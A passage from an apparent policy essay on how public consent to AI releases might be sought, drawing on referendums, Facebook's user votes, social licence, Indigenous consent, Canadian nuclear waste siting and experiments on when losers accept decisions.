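Courts and councils can prevent a vote even where most residents would welcome one. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several planned votes that never happened. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that campaigners wanted to put to a vote, and the mayor pointed out that it could pass the ordinance again at its next meeting. In Wilmington, Ohio, the state Supreme Court kept a measure to restrict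 data centers off the ballot (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

### Votes on AI itself

No country appears to have held a national vote on whether to release an AI system. Campaigners in Ohio want a statewide vote on a 25-megawatt limit for data centers, but that vote would be about buildings rather than AI systems. They had until July 2026 to collect 413,487 valid signatures for their constitutional amendment, and they now hope to put it on the ballot in 2027. They will need more signatures for that, because Ohio bases the number on turnout in the last election for governor and turnout in November was a record, as Kasler (2026) explains in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data*.

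Switzerland holds more referendums than any other country, and some have dealt with questions related to AI deployment. In 2023 voters in the canton of Geneva added a right to "digital integrity" to their constitution, with about 94% in favour. The new right protects people against the misuse of their data and includes a right to live offline. It might limit how the authorities use AI, but voters did not approve or forbid any particular system.

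The nearest example may be California's Proposition 25, a binding referendum in November 2020 on a state law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. In these assessments, a statistical tool scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. 56% of voters rejected the law, which stopped it from taking effect. The tools were much simpler than today's AI, but many of the people they scored would have had no choice about being scored, as with the software that screens job applicants.

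### Facebook's user votes

A company can also promise to obey a vote, even if no law requires one. In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and many users thought the new wording let the company keep their photographs and messages forever. After about a week of protests, Facebook restored the old terms and promised to let users vote on future changes. It would hold a vote if a proposed change attracted more than 7,000 comments, and the result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part and advisory otherwise.

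| Vote | Active users | Votes | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 666,000 | 0.3% | 74% for new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 343,000 | 0.04% | 87% against new policies | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 669,000 | 0.07% | 88% against changes that included ending the votes | Ended the votes |

The system's defenders needed about 300 million people to vote in December 2012 to save it. That was roughly 450 times the actual turnout and more than twice the turnout in the US presidential election a month earlier.

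Facebook had reasons for both setting the threshold and abolishing the votes. The 589,000 people who opposed the changes in December 2012 were about 0.06% of its users, and it would be odd to let so few decide for a billion others. The company also said the 7,000-comment rule encouraged people to post many comments rather than thoughtful ones, and campaigners had asked supporters to paste in the same text.

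The turnout threshold was flawed because everyone who did not vote helped the company. Such a threshold can even reward a proposal's supporters for not voting. Suppose 1,000 users can vote, 250 want to reject the company's proposal and 60 want to accept it. If all 310 vote, turnout is 31%, the result is binding and the proposal fails. If the 60 supporters don't vote, turnout falls to 25%, the result is no longer binding, and the company can adopt the proposal anyway.

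Under the threshold, silence also counted as permission, even though the votes did not meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. Many users did not know that the votes were taking place or when they ended. Facebook could have told them with a prominent notice on every page, but a higher turnout could only have reduced its freedom to act.

Facebook could have kept the 30% threshold and reversed its effect, so that a change failed unless 30% of users voted and most of them approved. The company would then have had a strong reason to publicise the vote, but changing its terms would have been almost impossible, even to fix something everyone disliked. A lower threshold would be more practical, though the rule for what happens when too few people vote would still matter more than the exact number.

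### The social licence

Mining companies faced questions of local permission before AI companies did. A mine may have all its government permits and still face blockades from people who live nearby. In 1997 Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, began using the term "social licence to operate" for a local community's continuing acceptance of a project. Unlike a government permit, this licence has no issuing office or written terms.

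The consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier proposed measuring a project's social licence. In their scheme, a community can withhold the licence, accept the project, approve of it, or identify with it so strongly that residents defend it as their own. Interviewers ask residents and local groups how far they agree with statements about, for example, whether the company keeps its promises or listens to them. The company averages the answers into a score and can repeat the survey every few months.

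This is an approval signal, although its name makes it sound like a permit. It can still be very useful, because a mine manager may learn from a falling score that people are angry about dust or broken promises months before anyone blocks a road. Governments rarely change permits in response to such complaints, and a company that takes the score seriously may treat its neighbours much better.

However, the company normally pays for the survey, decides who belongs to the community and chooses how to respond to the results. If the score falls, the company doesn't have to stop mining. John Owen and Deanna Kemp, who study mining and communities, argued in 2013 that the idea of a social licence had mostly helped companies manage the risk of opposition. Residents who want to "withdraw" a social licence usually have to protest or sue, so they don't have much of a right to refuse.

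### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples can appeal to a stronger standard. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, refers to their free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means that nobody coerces or manipulates them, "prior" means that they decide before a government approves the project or work begins, and "informed" means that they have the relevant information in a form they can use. Each people decides collectively through its own institutions, so individual members do not each have a veto.

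Governments and Indigenous leaders disagree about how much power the standard gives Indigenous peoples. For most projects, the Declaration requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Canada's government and several others have said that this is not a veto. Many Indigenous leaders reply that a government isn't really asking for consent if it can go ahead after a refusal. The wording on hazardous materials is stricter. States must ensure that nobody stores or disposes of them on Indigenous lands without consent.

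Even a signed agreement may not be enough to establish consent. In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, which people had used as long as 46,000 years ago. The company had signed a broad agreement with the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, in 2011, and a minister had given permission in 2013. Archaeologists then found that the site was far more important than anyone had known. When the traditional owners learned that a blast was near, they asked the company to stop, but it said it could not safely remove the explosives. The traditional owners had new information and had changed their minds, but they had no practical way to withdraw their agreement.

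### Canada's nuclear waste

Canada's search for a place to bury its nuclear waste shows how consent can work in stages. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear companies fund, has to find a permanent site for several million bundles of used reactor fuel. In 2010 it invited communities to volunteer, and 22 came forward. The organisation promised to build only in an area with willing hosts, and said a community could withdraw at any time before signing a final agreement.

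By 2024 it had narrowed the choice to two areas in Ontario. One was near Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and the township of Ignace, which has about 1,200 people. The other was in the municipality of South Bruce, on the traditional territory of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation.

In April 2024, Ignace asked its residents whether they favoured the township becoming a willing host. About 640 people voted, and 77% said yes. The result was advisory, but the council voted unanimously in July to go ahead. South Bruce held a formal referendum in October, which under Ontario law would bind the council if at least half of the electorate took part. Turnout was 69%, so the result was binding, and the yes side won by 78 votes out of more than 3,100.

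In November, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation asked its members a narrower question, and they agreed to let the project proceed to detailed studies of the site. The Nation said explicitly that this was not approval of the repository, and that it would carry out its own assessment and approval process, based on its own laws, before any construction. The organisation chose the site later that month, before the Saugeen Ojibway Nation had made a decision.

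Both host communities said yes, but to different things. Ignace declared itself willing to host the repository, while Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed only to find out more before deciding. Agreeing in stages suits a project whose risks become clearer with study, and it could suit an AI system too. A community might agree to a limited trial without agreeing to a general release.

In March, before its residents voted, Ignace had signed a hosting agreement worth about $170 million to the town over the life of the project. Opponents said the organisation was buying consent from a poor town. The town's defenders could reply that people who take on a risk for the whole country deserve to be paid, and that signing first let residents know the terms when they voted. Both arguments have some merit, because an offer that is generous to a rich town may be hard for a struggling one to refuse.

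The process also left some people out. The site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace and outside its boundaries. People in smaller settlements closer to the site, and in towns along the roads that may carry the waste, could not take part in the township's vote. In December 2024 Eagle Lake First Nation went to court, arguing that the site was in its territory too and that the organisation had wrongly refused to treat it as a host.

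### Would voters have blocked every technology?

The data center results alone might suggest that the public will vote against any new technology it fears, and there is historical support for this. American towns held hundreds of votes on adding fluoride to drinking water in the 1950s and 1960s, and voters rejected it in most of them, although fluoride prevents tooth decay. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars in 1900, and its voters rejected several attempts to lift the ban before agreeing in 1925.

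But voters have also accepted technologies that had powerful critics. In 1998 two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified crops. In 2005 they approved a five-year moratorium on growing such crops, so they seem to have distinguished between a sweeping ban and a temporary one. Californians voted in 2004 to spend $3 billion on stem cell research. Ignace and the Finnish municipality of Eurajoki even agreed to host nuclear waste. Eurajoki's council could have vetoed a repository but voted 20 to 7 to accept one.

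Delay can still do harm, and a 25-year wait for an AI system that could cure diseases would be much worse than a 25-year wait for cars. This is a good argument against holding a referendum on every new product. It is weaker for a system that could do irreversible harm, because the decision to release it may not be reversible, as Graubünden's decision on cars was.

### Conditions that a yes or no leaves out

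Voters in a referendum cannot attach conditions to a yes. Some Californians voted no on Proposition 25 to protect cash bail, while others disliked cash bail but feared that the algorithmic risk scores that would replace it would be biased against Black defendants. The 56% who voted no therefore did not share a view of algorithms, and the result gave the legislature little idea of what to try next.

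Adding more options to a referendum does not always make it clearer what voters want. In 1980 Sweden offered voters three plans for nuclear power, all of which would eventually phase it out. The two most popular received about 39% each, and politicians argued for decades about what the voters had wanted.

Separate questions can work better because they let voters express a condition that a single answer could not. On one day in 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear power stations and rejected a plan to phase out the existing ones. A ballot on AI could similarly ask about a limited release and a general release separately. The proposal itself can also include conditions, as in Grove City, and a citizens' assembly could draft them before the public votes.

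### When a vote affects outsiders

Voters in one place cannot consent for people elsewhere or protect themselves from what those people allow. In 1978 Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. It never opened, but the vote could not stop Czechoslovakia from later starting to build reactors at Temelín, near the Austrian border. A country that voted to ban an AI system might keep it out of local shops and offices, but could not stop the effects of an accident elsewhere from reaching it.

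Governments can also change the result by changing who gets to decide. In a 1993 survey in the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, about half of the residents were willing to accept a nuclear waste repository. The wider canton of Nidwalden voted against the plan in 1995 and again in 2002. Parliament then passed a law that removed the cantons' veto and left a possible national referendum as the final check. Supporters of the repository would say this kept a few people from blocking a solution the whole country needs, while opponents would say it took the decision away from voters because they had rejected the plan.

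Local and national votes are still useful because a town or country can refuse a system for itself, even though its voters cannot authorise a worldwide release. Canada required both a municipality and a First Nation to agree to its waste site. If either refused, the organisation could look for another site. A worldwide AI release has no alternative site, so requiring every country to agree would let a single government stop it for everyone.

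## Which decisions people accept as legitimate

About 1,500 residents of South Bruce voted against hosting Canada's nuclear waste and lost by 78 votes. Political scientists call the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a result "losers' consent", though the term describes an attitude rather than an act of permission.

People who get the outcome they want tend to be satisfied however the decision was made. A patient who wants her hospital to use an AI system will probably be content whether a minister, a panel of experts or a referendum approves it, while a patient who fears the system has more reason to ask who decided and how. Any decision on a widely used AI system would disappoint millions of people, and winning their acceptance is a harder test of the process than satisfying those who agree with the outcome.

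### Parliament, mini-public or referendum

In an experiment for *Scaling Up*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read about an invented decision that went against their answer, attributed at random to either parliament or a referendum. Some also read that a mini-public had made a recommendation beforehand, which the decision either followed or overruled.

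Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision from 0 to 10. The regression results give these average scores:

| Role of the mini-public | Fairness, parliament decides | Fairness, referendum decides | Acceptance, parliament decides | Acceptance, referendum decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Overruled | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
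| Followed | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

On average, a referendum raised participants' ratings of fairness by about 1.5 points and of acceptance by 1.2. Involving a mini-public of fellow citizens raised them by only 0.7 and 0.4, and the gain in acceptance came almost entirely from cases where the final decision followed the mini-public's recommendation. People were therefore more willing to accept a decision that went against them when the mini-public had recommended it than when the mini-public had taken their side and been overruled.

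Governments often overrule mini-publics. Germann and colleagues note that the French government rejected 53% of the recommendations from its citizens' convention on climate and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. In the Irish experiment, people accepted decisions that overruled the mini-public about as much as decisions made without one, but a similar experiment in Belgium found that overruling a mini-public could make people view the process less favourably. These results suggest that convening an assembly on AI and then ignoring it is unlikely to make a government's decision more legitimate in people's eyes and might make it less so.

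The benefits were concentrated among people who distrusted politicians, and a mini-public made no difference among those with high trust. The scenario was imaginary, and only about 40% of participants could later recall exactly who had decided and what the outcome was. The results were similar among those who could.

The make-up of a mini-public also affects whether losers accept a decision. In a later Irish experiment with 1,308 people, a mini-public that closely mirrored the population made losers more accepting. That gain fell by about half when members who had initially opposed the losers' view were over-represented by five percentage points, and disappeared at 20 points. A sceptic who lost at the Swiss assembly could have objected that the other side was over-represented, since the organisers did not balance the group on attitudes to AI.

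Public participation also affects perceived legitimacy outside Europe. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, asked 2,083 South Koreans about plans to build a park and merge schools. Both supporters and opponents of each plan rated the process as more legitimate if they read that the local authority had consulted a citizens' forum. The effect was larger among people with a low opinion of political elites. However, the comparison group read that the authority had decided without public participation, an omission they might otherwise have overlooked.

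### How much depends on the outcome

Everyone lost in Germann and colleagues' experiment, so it cannot show whether the process matters more than the result. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, varied both the process and the result in 28 Swedish experiments, mostly with high-school students. Some students read that experts, politicians or voters had decided whether to ban religious symbols in schools. In other experiments, the researchers gave school classes an average of $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration, and varied how each class made the choice.

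Whether people got the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence on their acceptance. It also affected how fair they thought the process was, so losers could judge the same vote to be less fair than winners did. Esaiasson and colleagues concluded that governments can do little to win acceptance of a policy by choosing a better procedure. In two Norwegian experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, a favourable outcome likewise made a decision much more acceptable.

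*Process vs. Outcome* (Werner and Marien, 2022) draws on twelve experiments to argue that participation should be compared with ordinary decisions by elected representatives, not with an ideal in which citizens do not mind losing. Suppose that when officials decide, winners rate a decision 8 out of 10 and losers rate it 4, and that a referendum raises the losers' rating to 5 and leaves the winners' at 8. The outcome still matters three times as much as the procedure, but the referendum has made the losers more accepting. This comparison does not show whether that gain justifies the cost of a referendum.

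Both sides' findings are evidence against using general satisfaction to judge a decision about AI. If 70% of the public wanted a system and the government approved it, most people would probably call the process fair even if a minister had made the decision alone. A survey would have to report the answers of the other 30% separately to show how they judged the process.

### Turnout, margin and the status quo

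Whether voters accept a referendum's result as legitimate also depends on the turnout and the size of the majority. In a Norwegian experiment on European Union membership, Arnesen and three colleagues (2019) varied both, along with which side won. The share of people who thought the government should follow the result ranged from a quarter to nearly everyone. People whose side lost were much less likely to think so, and it took a larger majority to persuade them.

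This makes it a bigger problem that the Statement on Superintelligence sets no threshold for strong buy-in. If the public voted 55% to 45% to allow superintelligence, many supporters would probably call that strong buy-in and many opponents would not. Setting the threshold before the vote would prevent either side from choosing a figure to suit the result, though it wouldn't make the losers happy.

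Later studies extended the work to other countries. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond the Ballot* that turnout and margin mattered in all seven European countries they examined, partly because people worried that a majority of those who voted might not be a majority of the public. *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, based on surveys of 17,956 people in six countries, found that people need more persuading to accept a change they oppose than to accept a status quo they dislike.

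All these experiments concerned EU membership, but if the same holds for AI, the timing of a vote could affect who accepts the result. Before a system's release, its opponents would face an unwanted change. Once millions of people rely on it, a ban would be the change, and the system's users would be less willing to accept losing. A company that releases a system first and supports a referendum later would gain an advantage even if the vote were fair.

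### After real votes

People may accept defeat less readily in a real referendum than in an imaginary one, since losing an imaginary one has no consequences. *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’* used repeated surveys conducted around the time of five referendums in Bavaria, Finland and the Netherlands. Support for holding referendums fell among the losers in nearly every case, and there was very little evidence that it rose among the winners.

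A study of a local referendum in a Belgian neighbourhood was more encouraging. Researchers surveyed 1,049 people in that neighbourhood and a similar one that held no vote. Support for the political system rose after the referendum because the winners became more supportive, while the losers' support did not fall significantly. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since people can become less keen on referendums without losing faith in the political system.

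Losing repeatedly may hurt perceived legitimacy more than losing once. *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* argues that people who keep losing will start to doubt even a fair process, and eventually the system behind it. A clerk who votes against automation in the office, the hospital and the school, and loses every time, might conclude that the votes are a sham even if officials counted them correctly.

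### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

In most of these experiments, people already knew the body that made the decision. Irish adults, for example, know what their parliament is, even if they distrust it. No body has an accepted role in approving the most capable AI systems, so the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results, weighted to match the adult population.

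Respondents rated how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, and 78% gave a 6 or higher out of 10, including 48% who gave a 10. They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

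"None of the above" was the most common answer, so no institution on the list received a majority. Of the people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is plausible for many respondents, but the list had no separate "don't know" option, so the answer also covers people who distrusted every institution on it. The survey results can't be used to separate these two groups. People without an opinion might come to accept a new AI agency after learning how it works, but those who have considered and rejected all the options would be much harder to win over.

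The survey's wording also combined two jobs, operating an AI system and inspecting it. Any respondent who trusted a company to operate the system but wanted a government to inspect it, just as airlines fly planes and regulators check them, had to choose one or the other.

People who cared more about oversight were more likely to favour international control. Each extra point on the importance scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. Yet national feeling was also strong, with 72% rating US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. The preference for partnerships fits Bryson Gillette's poll, in which international scientific organisations ranked first. But respondents were judging a partnership with no named members, powers or record, and a real one that included China might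 be less popular.

### When AI helps to explain the decision

AI might help people accept decisions that go against them. Participants in an experiment by Anthis and colleagues rated AI agents about as fair as direct discussion for dividing AI safety budgets, but few people lose outright when a budget is divided.

In a study by Billen and Bernhard-Rump, *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers*, 1,552 people in Germany discussed either euthanasia or alcohol sales online for ten days and then voted. Winners accepted the result more than losers did, but the gap was smaller among people who thought the discussion had included diverse views. An AI feature that suggested replying to opposing comments tended to make discussions seem more diverse. The effects were modest, and people inclined to accept the result may also have been inclined to see the discussion as diverse.

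Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied only losers. They recruited 181 Americans through Prolific to vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and priority for domestic job applicants. The experiment tested two uses of AI, separately and together:

- In an interview of about 45 minutes, an AI asked participants aloud about their lives and their views on these subjects.
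- An interactive display placed people who had given such interviews along a scale of predicted support for each proposal. Participants could click on them to read about their lives and hear recordings of their experiences.

Everyone then learned that each decision had gone against them. Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the display trusted the decisions more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood them better (by 0.77). They were also more willing to abide by the decisions (by 0.34), though the evidence for this was weaker. Their views on the policies hardly changed, so the display seems to have made losing more acceptable without persuading people that they had been wrong.

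The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly increase their trust. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took losing harder. If that is right, a company that interviews its users about a release and then disregards their answers could face more resentment than one that never asks. But 181 people is a small sample for comparing four groups. The decisions also concerned pay and hiring, so reactions to a decision about AI might differ.

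### Accepted but unfair, fair but resented

Fulay and colleagues made up the decisions in their experiment. They fixed each result in advance, then selected genuine interview recordings so that average support among the displayed interviewees matched it. Supporters and opponents of a $30 minimum wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. Some participants suspected that the percentages "were not real", but one was reassured by hearing their own recording in the display.

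This was a reasonable way to make sure that everyone lost, and no policy depended on it. But it shows that people can come to trust a process that has no right to bind them. A company could use the same kind of display, with real voices and a carefully chosen crowd, to present a decision it had already made, and measure a genuine rise in perceived legitimacy. Robert MacCoun, who reviewed research on fair procedures, warned that people's strong preference for such procedures leaves them open to manipulation.

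A fair process can also fail to win acceptance. Suppose a town holds a well-informed vote on police use of facial recognition, with equal campaign spending and an honest count, and approves it by 51% to 49%. A year later, most of those who voted against it still call the vote illegitimate. If a court has already found that the town had the power to decide and that the system violates nobody's rights, their objection does not invalidate the result. But it may affect whether the policy lasts, because opponents can campaign to reverse it or refuse to cooperate with the police.

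People who lose a vote have the strongest motive to look for faults that winners overlook, so their complaints also deserve checking. After a vote on a police AI system, one resident might say the vote was unfair because her side lost, and another that the police hid the system's error rate until after polling day. A survey of perceived legitimacy would count both as dissatisfied, but only the second has given a reason to hold the vote again.
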